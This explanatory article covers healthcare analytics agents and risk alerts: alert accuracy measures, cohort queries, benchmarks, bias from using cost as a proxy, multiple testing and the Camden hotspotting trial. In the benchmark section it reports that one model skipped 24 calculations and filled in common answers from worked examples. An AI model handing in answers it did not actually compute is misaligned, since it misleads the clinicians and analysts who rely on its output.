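# Healthcare analytics agents that find at-risk patients and issue alerts: reliability, false alerts and clinical oversight

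## What the agents do, from patient record to risk alert

Healthcare analytics agents are computer programs that search patient records for people or groups at risk and notify staff about them. Hospitals use such software to identify ward patients who are getting sicker. Insurers and health programmes use it to find people who have missed a test or a medication review. In the strict sense, an analytics agent pursues a monitoring or analysis goal over several steps, choosing its own queries and tools without a person prompting each step. Much of the software called an analytics agent does less. Most of the evidence on automated alerts comes from risk models, which are older and simpler. A risk model is a formula, usually fitted to past records, that turns a patient's data into a number.

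People in the field use "agent" loosely. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, says that agents differ from other AI because "they take some action", even one as small as making a call or preparing a summary. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: work in steps where one output shapes the next, call outside tools or databases as needed, keep a memory across steps, or divide work among coordinated modules. It excludes static prediction. A risk model that simply sends its alerts to a pager fits Shah's description because it takes an action, but it doesn't meet the survey's definition because it does none of the four things.

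### One patient, step by step

Ruth Hale is an invented patient. She is 71 and has pneumonia, and she is on a general ward.

At two in the morning a nurse measures the patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level. The nurse types the readings into the electronic record perhaps forty minutes later. The patient's latest blood test dates from the previous morning. A free-text note records that she seemed confused at supper, but software that takes in only numeric fields does not process the note.

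The software then checks whether she belongs to the cohort, the group of patients selected by shared criteria. Here the cohort is every adult on a general ward except those receiving only comfort care. If her record has the wrong ward code, the software excludes her, and no later step will add her back.

The model gives each patient in the cohort a risk score, a number that ranks patients by their predicted chance of dying or being transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. Hospital staff set the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies someone, at 0.15, though they could have chosen a different figure. One patient's score rises overnight from 0.08 to 0.17, so the system sends an alert.

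The alert goes to the nurse in charge as a phone message. Another hospital might show a coloured flag that staff see only when they open the record, or page the rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. The nurse finds Ruth Hale confused and breathing fast, and calls a doctor, who gives oxygen and changes the antibiotic. Hale improves, and 24 hours pass with no transfer.

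The alert may have kept the patient out of intensive care, but by the usual definition it was false because she did not have the predicted outcome within the stated period. When developers update the model on newer records months later, they will include hers as a case in which a patient had alarming readings but came to no harm.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes a design for kidney care that runs in much the same order, with layers for perception, cognition, planning and control, action, and learning. The added planning layer would break a goal, such as preventing avoidable kidney injury, into tasks and put them in order, which a risk model does not do. The paper does not report a trial of a working system.

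### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 patients once each, and 50 of them deteriorate within 24 hours.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags, here 40 of 50 (80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950 (90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the predicted outcome, here 40 of 135 (about 30%). The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, so staff here check about 3.4 alerts to find one true case. A vendor can truthfully report 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity even though about seven in ten of the alerts a ward nurse receives are false.

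Moving the threshold changes all of these figures. If the hospital raises it so that alerts fall to 68, of which 30 are true, specificity rises to 96% and PPV to 44%. But sensitivity drops to 60%, so ten more patients deteriorate without an alert.

Another common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes the scores before anyone picks a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorated with each of the 950 who did not gives 47,500 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.85 would mean the right order in 40,375 pairs, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not measure how many alerts a ward will receive.

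Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Among 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should deteriorate. If only five do, the model overstates their risk fourfold. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order of patients stays the same, but it lowers Ruth Hale's score from 0.17 to 0.085, so her alert is never sent.

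### Three kinds of system

A fixed risk model applies the same formula to every patient in its cohort at a set interval, often measured in minutes, and triggers an alert when a score crosses the threshold. Hospital staff use one such model, the Epic Deterioration Index from the records company Epic, to spot inpatients whose condition is worsening. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of an alert system that also activated the rapid response team automatically.

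Data-analysis agents look for groups and trends across many records. General practices in and around Nottingham, in England's National Health Service, have tried one called ClinQueryAgent. Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinQueryAgent* that 128 staff from 15 practices, covering 148,319 patients, held 354 chats with it during testing. The staff included doctors, pharmacists, managers and data analysts. One practice manager wanted a list of patients aged 75 or older on 15 or more medications who had not had a structured medication review, which is effectively a list of at-risk patients.

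The agent starts from a question in ordinary English. It searches a library of 16,452 "concepts", each a named set of medical codes, and has to narrow down the results, since "diabetes" alone returns 407. It joins the chosen concepts into a logical statement such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". The host system translates the statement into a database query and runs it. The language model never receives patient data, and the user can read and correct the logic before relying on the resulting list.

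That check matters because the lists contain errors. Boyle and colleagues tested the agent on 82 questions built from real requests. On average, the fullest version found 74% of the patients who belonged in the cohort, and 71% of the patients it returned belonged there. The F1 score combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers asked all the questions in one long conversation, the score of a simpler version that did its own concept searching fell from 0.66 to 0.12. Giving the searches to a separate sub-agent prevented this drop. The fullest version's accuracy may be enough for a first draft that an analyst then corrects, but it would be poor for alerts sent without review.

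ClinQueryAgent also waits for a person to ask a question, so it meets only part of the strict definition, although it chooses its own steps. The same is true of much of this category. *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026), from the drug company Bayer, compared agents that choose their own steps with a fixed sequence of steps on epidemiological questions. With capable models, the agents were more accurate by an average of 27 percentage points on databases in their original layout and 20 points on standardized ones, but they made more tool calls and took longer to run. Projects at Bayer have used the system for work such as feasibility assessment, with experts guiding the analysis.

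The Mayo Clinic appears to be moving towards searches that run without a request. Halamka and Cerrato, in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, write that the clinic's triage agent is in production and that a "Pattern Discovery Agent" is nearly complete. The clinic also plans a single safety score for nurses that would combine the risks of falls, infections, pressure injuries, medication-related events and deterioration. Halamka and Cerrato both work for the Mayo Clinic Platform, and they give no error rates for any of these tools.

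A language-model agent that monitors patients can read free text as well as numbers, keep a running memory of each case and write its own alerts. In Ruth Hale's case, it could connect the note about confusion with her faster breathing and explain the connection in a sentence. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) introduces ICUGuardian, an agent of this kind for intensive care. Its developers tested it by replaying past records, not on live patients.

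Hospital use has so far come with tighter limits. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system that runs on a hospital's own premises for its physicians. Six fixed threshold rules raise the warning signals. For example, a long-term blood sugar reading (HbA1c) of 6.1% triggers a prediabetes signal. Another component summarises the past year's trend. The language model then writes up the result, with instructions to copy the trend summary word for word rather than work out the trend itself, so it has little influence on who gets flagged. A physician starts the process by retrieving a patient's record, so the system does not monitor patients around the clock.

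### How far the software may act

A system of any type may do anything from showing a number to acting on it. Xu and colleagues set out four levels of autonomy, with minimum controls for each. The table applies these levels to the invented patient.

| Level | What the software may do | In Ruth Hale's case | Minimum oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, suggest only | Show scores, summaries or advice | Her score appears in the record | A person stays responsible; claims trace back to evidence |
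| A1, draft for sign-off | Prepare work that a person must approve | An order for a blood test waits for the doctor | Explicit approval; a history of edits |
| A2, execute with gates | Take bounded actions after rule checks | The rapid response team gets a page | Narrow access; human authorization for high-risk steps |
| A3, autonomous execution | Finish a task of several steps without approval at each | The software orders the test, checks the result and pages the team | Preset scope; live supervision; an immediate stop mechanism |

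Paging a team fits best at A2, since the page pulls people away from other patients but doesn't commit anyone to a treatment. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, which has no level for software that acts alone. Its top level is agents under human supervision, such as software that gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

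Autonomy has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. The alert system in Xi's summary uses a risk model to summon a team, while ClinQueryAgent, a far more elaborate program, produces a list that a person can check. A hospital that reserved its strictest controls for its most sophisticated software would apply them to the less autonomous of these two systems.

In the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, high-risk or irreversible actions always required human approval, and tools for diagnosis and decision support sat at A0 or A1. Automation has gone further in administrative work. HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, describes agents that automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. ECU Health in North Carolina says an agent that summarises records for transfer-centre nurses saves about 20 hours of chart review a week.

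### How much of the evidence comes from live care

In a prospective study, researchers set a plan and then follow patients as they receive care. A retrospective study runs the software over stored records, so its alerts cannot reach a nurse or benefit a patient. In their review *Clinical AI agents*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) find that prospective evaluation of agents in routine practice remains "relatively limited", and that most of the evidence consists of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual work.

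Other reviews found few pilot deployments or prospective studies. Of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks (standard test sets with known answers), 38 used simulations and 30 used retrospective clinical data. Only six were pilot deployments, and another six were prospective studies. Their search ended in October 2025, so newer trials are missing, but *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, whose search ran into December 2025, shows the same pattern in 43 studies. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an earlier review of 20 studies of clinical agents, none of which was a multi-centre prospective trial.

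Products appear no better tested. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) graded 29 agents on a four-tier scale in *AI agents in clinical practice*. Twenty were in the bottom tier, which means they had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine were in the next tier, which requires only early tests or observations. None reached the tiers that require a prospective study of clinical impact or a trial with outcomes that matter to patients. Little of this research is specifically about alerts. Xu, Li and colleagues sort their agents into nine areas of use, from diagnosis to hospital administration, and patient monitoring is not one of them.

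Much of the evidence therefore has to come from studies of older risk models, which is reasonable partly because agents use risk models as components. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes AgentMD, an agent that builds a collection of clinical risk calculators and selects among them for each patient. Language models do these calculations badly without help. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment in which calculators built for the task cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA models. The review advises letting validated tools do the calculations while the language model directs requests to them and explains the results, but an agent built that way inherits any flaws in the calculators.

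The last step, in which staff receive the alerts, also stays the same. A nurse with 135 alerts and 40 true cases has the same workload whether a formula or a language model produced the alerts. Studies of fixed models that hospitals have run on live patients, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, are therefore direct evidence about thresholds, false alerts and staff responses.

Studies of risk calculators are much weaker evidence about the steps an agent takes before it calculates a score. Xu, Ko and Kvedar warn that errors can cascade through an agent's dependent steps before a person intervenes. An agent that selects the wrong cohort and then uses a sound calculator will return accurate scores for the wrong patients, and a study of the calculator would not reveal the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for evaluating the whole sequence of decisions and actions as well as the single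 response. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic similarly call for tests of whether an agent completes a task from end to end and escalates to a person when it should.

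## Building a patient cohort from incomplete records

A manager at a health programme wants a list of "patients with poorly controlled diabetes who have missed follow-up". The programme's database holds codes, numbers and dates in separate tables and has no column that identifies these patients, so an analytics agent has to turn each part of the request into conditions a computer can check. Agents often write these conditions in SQL, the standard language for querying database tables.

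### From a request to a query

An agent looking for patients with diabetes might start with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that hospitals and clinics use to record diagnoses. In the tenth revision, codes beginning with E11 cover type 2 diabetes and those beginning with E10 cover type 1. American records from before October 2015 mostly use the ninth revision, which puts both types under 250. An agent that searches only for E11 misses people with type 1 diabetes, people whose only diabetes code is from the ninth revision, and people whose doctor never entered a code. Prescriptions can identify some of these patients. A patient on long-term insulin almost certainly has diabetes, but metformin is weaker evidence because doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome.

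"Poorly controlled" usually refers to HbA1c, the long-term blood sugar test, and a common cutoff is 9%. The agent must decide whether the latest result has to exceed the cutoff or any past result is enough. It must also check the units, because many laboratories outside the United States report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, where 9% is about 75. Searching those results for values above 9 would class every patient as poorly controlled.

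"Missed follow-up" could mean a missed appointment, no visit for six months or no HbA1c test for a year. If the agent uses the last definition and also requires an HbA1c above 9% in the past year, no patient can meet both conditions. The query runs without an error but returns an empty list. To get a usable list, the agent has to use each patient's last result before the gap, however old it is.

Then the agent joins the tables, matching diagnoses to test results by patient number. An ordinary join keeps only patients who appear in both tables, so it drops a patient with a diabetes code and no HbA1c on record, though she may be the most overdue for testing. The join also produces a row for every combination of a patient's diagnoses and tests, so an agent that counts rows will count a patient with one diagnosis and four tests four times.

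The table shows the effect of these choices in an invented clinic with 10,000 adult patients. The starting query requires an E11 code, a latest HbA1c above 9% and no HbA1c test in the past 12 months. Each later row shows the starting query with one change.

| Change to the query | Patients listed | Who joins or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| Add type 1 codes and ninth-revision codes | 74 | 14 join, with type 1 diabetes or only an old code |
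| Lower the HbA1c cutoff to 8% | 105 | 45 join, with moderately high results |
| Accept any past result above 9% | 88 | 28 join, whose latest result was better |
| Keep patients with no HbA1c on record | 85 | 25 join, whose blood sugar control is unknown |
| Also require a recorded missed appointment | 22 | 38 leave, most of whom never booked one |

All six are defensible readings of the manager's sentence, and the longest list is almost five times the length of the shortest.

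Some information missing from the codes appears in free-text notes, such as a letter mentioning that another hospital manages the patient's diabetes. Running a language model over every note is expensive. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which the model reads notes only for patients who can't be classified from codes and test results. In the invented clinic, these might be the patients who take insulin but have no diabetes code. The paper's own focus is how to handle changes to the cohort definition while the agent is working. If the manager lowers the cutoff to 8% halfway through, the agent has to redo every step that depended on the old figure.

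Models also miss information when they read charts. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) used 1,268 artificial patients whose true conditions were known. The best of ten models reconstructed patients' problem lists with a severity-weighted F1 score of 0.73. That matched the average of seven physicians on a comparable subset, but the best physician scored 0.89. When summarising a chart, the best model missed about half of the clinically relevant findings.

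### What a missing test can mean

Three more invented patients have type 2 diabetes and no HbA1c test on record for the past 14 months. Anna feels well and hasn't bothered to come in. Ben has his blood tested at another hospital, which doesn't send its results to the clinic. Carla lost her insurance and can't afford the visit. Their database rows look identical, but each patient needs a different response. A phone call may be enough for Anna, the clinic needs to get Ben's results from the other hospital, and a reminder letter won't help Carla.

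Real charts contain only what clinicians documented. Park and colleagues point out that this also makes agents hard to test, because a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning or from an incomplete record. A careful agent would report that it can't tell whether Carla's diabetes is under control. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tested agents on matched charts, found that written guidance raised the share of fully successful answers but made agents worse at labelling cases that had insufficient evidence, though the effects varied across models. The paper concludes that failed retrieval can hide errors of interpretation. For instance, an agent that finds no records may answer "insufficient evidence" and be right by luck.

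Patients wrongly left out of a cohort are much harder to notice than patients wrongly included. When a diabetes list includes someone without the disease, a nurse opens the chart, sees the mistake and removes the name. But a patient left off the list triggers no alert, so nobody has a reason to open the chart, and an agent that reruns the same faulty query every hour will keep leaving that patient out.

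The usual accuracy figures don't reveal the problem either, because hospitals tend to calculate them within the cohort. Suppose 100 patients will have the outcome that a risk model predicts, but the cohort query finds only 75 of them. If the model flags 60 of those 75, the hospital would report 80% sensitivity, even though the true figure across all 100 patients is 60%.

### How well agents query health records

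Researchers measure query errors with benchmarks. An influential early one, EHRSQL (2022), has 24,411 questions for a model to translate into SQL. The questions are based on requests from more than 200 healthcare professionals. Later benchmarks let the agent explore the record and correct itself.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 300 tasks written by physicians, using the records of 100 patients. In one type of task, which is close to the diabetes example, the agent has to find a patient's last HbA1c and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70% of all tasks, including 85% of those that involved retrieving information and 54% of those that required an action. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,931 questions and records in FHIR, a widely used standard for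 exchanging health data. Each patient had about 9,000 entries on average, and the best agent answered half of the questions correctly.

Agents have since surpassed those scores, which were low partly because the earlier agents didn't know the local system. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had models write short instructions for themselves after failures, and the software kept a new instruction only if it fixed more tasks than it broke. On *MedAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting rose from 45% to 85%. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 89% with this check, but when the researchers applied each proposed instruction unchecked, it scored 40%, no better than with no instructions. Instructions written for *MedAgentBench* lowered the same model's score on *FHIR-AgentBench* from 52% to 47%, so a hospital can't assume that another system's instructions will help its own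 agent.

A recent model can be very accurate when it is given local conventions. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents worked examples and 51 questions that required several calculations on patient records. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly. Its predecessor, Opus 5, got 48 right when the questions came in five smaller groups, but only 27 when they came all at once. When it got all the questions at once, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the worked examples. Someone skimming the answers could easily have missed this.

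Questions about whole cohorts are harder, and *FHIR-AgentBench* left them out because retrieving many patients' records took too long. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes them among its 3,915 tasks on MIMIC-IV, a research database with the records of 365,000 patients from a Boston hospital. GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting scored 65%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 36%. GPT-5.4 averaged 85% on questions about one patient and 45% on questions about groups across six clinical topics. A small mistake in handling each patient can change who is in the group before the agent starts counting.

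Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, using 633 cohort questions written by experts. GPT-5-mini had the best overall score, 75%, and no model reached 70% on the hardest questions. Many failures came from what they call "cohort specification drift", such as loosening the diagnosis codes. Newer models may well do better on both benchmarks, but such drift would still be hard to see in the output.

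Several of the errors that Qiao and colleagues describe produced believable answers:

- A question concerned patients whose first hospital stay met certain conditions. The agent used each patient's first stay that met the conditions, even if it was their fifth, and counted 771 patients where the right answer was 250.
- Another question mentioned a later admission. The agent added a 30-day limit that nobody had requested, which cut the group from 14 patients to three.
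- For patients with ileus, a bowel obstruction, the agent looked up the codes, found the ninth-revision ones and then left them out of its query.

One of their cases is less clear-cut. An agent counted 33 patients with asthma and a prescription for acetaminophen, but the reference answer was 15. The agent had wrongly widened a specific asthma code to all asthma codes. It had also accepted any drug name containing "acetaminophen", which a clinician might well prefer because it includes combination pills. Some of the gap between these scores and 100% therefore reflects the benchmark's conventions, though probably not much. Reviewers checked 500 of the 954 tasks that every setup of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed, and judged 95% of those 500 valid.

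The team also classified 3,814 failures from two models, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the labelling. Kimi-K2.5 most often misread the request (38% of its failures), while GPT-4.1 most often made errors in the logic of the query (41%). Finding the right code was the second most common problem for both, at 29% and 32% respectively. Not knowing the codes explains only part of this, since large models in Warner, Grandhi and colleagues' *Medmarks* (2026) averaged about 95% on the easy portion of a medical coding test. Databases also have their own conventions. MIMIC-IV, for example, stores the diabetes code 250.00 as 25000.

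Lee and colleagues describe an agent that searched for a patient's breathing rate using the international code. The hospital had stored it under a local code, so the agent reported that no reading existed. Another agent searched for stoma output measurements among procedures, but they were filed as observations, so it answered 0 instead of 68. An empty result can still be correct, as it is for about 24% of the questions in *FHIR-AgentBench*.

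Agents are also inconsistent. When Qiao and colleagues ran a sample of 783 tasks four times, the strongest models got about 62% of tasks right on a single run but fewer than 53% right on all four. Faulty software makes agents less reliable still. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested agents on 100 *FHIR-AgentBench* questions while the tools that read the record malfunctioned in five ways. The open model GPT-OSS answered 27% correctly, compared with 35% when instructions covered the faults and 37% with a protective layer called MedGuard. The test couldn't establish that MedGuard was better than the instructions alone.

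### When cost stands in for illness

An agent can write a technically correct query that measures the wrong thing. Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give extra appointments and nursing support to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the programmes rank patients by predicted need. The database has no field for need, and developers have often predicted healthcare costs instead because insurers record every payment.

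Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It guided care management for over 70 million people, by one estimate in *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs from insurance claims and did not use race as an input. At one large academic hospital, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and counted their active chronic conditions. At the qualifying score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

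The algorithm was built to predict cost, and its predictions were about right for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes their lower use of care largely to barriers to access. Like Carla, a patient who can't get care has few bills, so a cost model gives her a low score.

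The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes this increase to replacing cost as the target, but the researchers found a smaller effect when they changed the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model trained to predict total costs and 26.7% under one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

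They also worked with the algorithm's developer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. The finding is therefore broader than *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* implies by stressing that the evidence came from one medical centre. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The study measured who would enter the programme but did not test whether the extra places made anyone healthier.

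*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer patients. It adds that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use will produce biased results. A model's inputs can introduce bias, as can its prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries, which indicate that a person sees doctors often but are not relevant to predicting strokes. The checklist has developers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and expected spending would not be an appropriate one for ranking patients in a diabetes programme.

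### Checking the cohort

The easiest check is to read the query. Qiao and colleagues had their reviewers check whether the question was clear, the SQL matched it, the medical terms had the right codes, and the retrieved records supported the answer. Experts disagreed about 35 of the 500 tasks before discussing them, mostly over the wording of time periods, what to count and how specific a code should be. Shen and colleagues score a query at zero if it fails any essential requirement. This suits cohorts because neat formatting can't make up for selecting the wrong patients.

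An agent can make this review easier by showing how many patients remain after each condition. In the invented clinic, the contradictory query might match 700 patients with diabetes, then 90 with a high result in the past year, then none. A reviewer who saw the drop from 90 to none would know to check the date rule.

Staff can also compare the total with a number they trust, such as the count from the clinic's diabetes register or last month's list. Staff who expected roughly 250 patients would have seen that the answer of 771 was wrong. Errors can cancel out in a total, so it helps to break it down by clinic and month. If one clinic's HbA1c tests fall to zero in March, its laboratory feed has probably failed.

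Agents can help with such checks but can't yet do them alone. Liu and colleagues planted impossible values, demographic conflicts and other errors in a set of eight tables with more than 800,000 rows. Claude Opus 5.5 checked value ranges, units, duplicates and agreement between tables, and found everything it had to find in four of eight audits. Comparing results with published research is a weaker safeguard. Lazzarini, Filippoupolitis and Arik's *Integrating Agentic AI With LLM Workflows for Cohort Comparison in Healthcare Analytics* describes a system that builds cohorts from claims and prescriptions, adjusts its comparisons for chance findings and has an agent search the literature for support. A cohort that left out every uninsured patient could pass both the statistical and the literature checks.

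Chart review is the most accurate way to check a patient list. A clinician reads the full records of a sample of patients and decides who belongs on the list. Reviewing all 60 listed patients would show how many of them belong there, but not how many patients the query missed. Finding missed patients requires reviewing excluded ones, and a random sample of those gives surprisingly weak evidence. If a clinician reviewed 300 of the 9,940 excluded patients and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 99 missed patients, which is more than the 60 on the list.

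Sampling patients who nearly qualified is more efficient: those who take insulin but have no diabetes code, those with a code but no HbA1c, and those just under the cutoff. Reviewers should also look separately at groups who have trouble getting care, such as uninsured patients, because a query can be right for most of the clinic and still miss nearly everyone like Carla.

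## Chance findings when many patterns are searched

Even if every cohort is correct, an agent that compares enough of them will find differences that are due only to chance. Suppose a health programme asks its agent which patients are falling behind on care. The agent sorts patients into 50 groups by clinic, age, language and diagnosis, and checks each group on 20 outcomes, such as missed visits, late blood tests and unfilled prescriptions. That makes 1,000 comparisons, which a computer can run in minutes.

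For each comparison, the agent calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the group were no different from the rest. Analysts conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so about 5% of comparisons with no real difference will be significant by chance. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a real difference and the tests have 80% power, meaning they detect four in five real differences. The agent will report 16 real differences and 49 false ones, which are 5% of the other 980. Even though its calculations are correct, about three quarters of its 65 findings are false.

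The proportion of findings that are false depends heavily on how many real differences there are. If 200 of the 1,000 were real, the agent would report 160 true findings and 40 false ones, so a fifth of its findings would be false. An agent that searches widely, with little reason to expect any particular pattern, is usually closer to the first case.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995:

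1. Choose the false discovery rate to accept, here 5%.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them.
3. Give each one a limit: its rank, divided by the number of tests, times the accepted rate.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
5. Report that result and every result ranked before it.

Here is the procedure for ten invented comparisons.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Reported? |
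|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.340 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.580 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | No | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the agent reports the first four results, including the third, which exceeds its own limit. It drops the fifth and sixth, which would have counted as significant if tested alone. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which is meant to avoid even one false finding, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and would keep only the first result.

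Reducing false findings in this way also means missing more real ones. In the search of 1,000 comparisons, if all 20 real differences were equally strong, the procedure would find roughly four of them, compared with 16 before correction, and almost no false ones. Accepting a false discovery rate of 20% would raise this to seven or eight real differences, along with about two false ones. That may be acceptable for a programme that follows up each finding with a phone call, but not for one that moves nurses between clinics in response to each finding.

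### Where the correction fails

The procedure works only if the agent counts every test it ran. Suppose an agent makes 200 comparisons where no real difference exists and reports only the ten with p-values below 0.05. If a reviewer applies the procedure to those ten, the limit for the largest p-value is 0.05, so all ten pass. If the reviewer applies it to all 200, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00025, and usually no findings would pass.

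Repeated testing causes a similar problem. An agent that tests a clinic's new data every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false finding within 30 days, even if nothing at the clinic changes. Correcting each day's batch of results separately doesn't lower that figure, because when none of the differences in a batch is real, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still allows a 5% chance of a false finding each day.

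Correcting p-values also cannot repair biased data. Suppose a clinic has several hundred patients like Ben, whose test results stay at another hospital. The clinic will seem to have a huge gap in testing, with a tiny p-value, so the procedure will rank it near the top. Collecting more records only makes the p-value smaller. Language models can introduce further biases when they sort patients by reading free-text notes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that the choice of model and settings for labelling text, which changes the data before any test is run, can create significant results where none should exist.

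### Small clinics at both ends of a ranking

Agents also rank clinics, wards and programmes, often without calculating a p-value. In a hypothetical group of 100 clinics, 50 have 25 patients each, 50 have 2,500 each, and every patient has a 20% chance of missing follow-up. The typical chance variation in a clinic's rate (its standard deviation) is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), where n is its number of patients. This is 8 percentage points for the small clinics and 0.8 for the large ones.

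About five of the small clinics will therefore record a rate of 32% or more, and about five will record 8% or less. Nearly all the large clinics will fall between 18% and 22%. If the agent lists the ten worst clinics and the ten best, both lists will consist of small clinics. A manager who looked at only one list might conclude that small clinics give better care or that they should be closed, depending on the list.

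One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each clinic's rate towards the overall average and pulls small clinics hardest. The strength of the pull depends on how much clinics really differ. If the pull is equivalent to adding 75 average patients to each clinic, a small clinic where eight of 25 patients missed follow-up gets an adjusted rate of 23%. A large clinic where 800 of 2,500 missed follow-up stays at about 32%, so it now ranks as worse than the small one.

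### Regression to the mean and the Camden trial

If the programme sends extra staff to the small clinics with the worst rates, most of those clinics will look better next year, but they would have looked better even without the staff. This is called regression to the mean. When people select something because one measurement was extreme, the next measurement tends to be closer to average, because part of the extreme was luck or a temporary problem. The same is true of patients. A person who has just had three hospital stays in six months is often at a low point and will probably have fewer in the next six.

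A programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how misleading this can be. The Camden Coalition used daily hospital data to find patients with frequent admissions, an approach it called hotspotting. A team of nurses, social workers and community health workers then visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues note in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (2024) that early observational studies were promising. Some of the same researchers had already tested the programme in a randomised trial, published in 2020.

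To qualify, an adult in hospital needed at least one other admission in the previous six months and at least two chronic conditions. Patients also needed at least two difficulties from a list that included homelessness, drug use, mental illness, little social support and five or more medications. People who met these criteria made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. The researchers randomly assigned 800 of them to the programme or to usual care. On average, patients in the programme received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls.

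Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is very unlikely.

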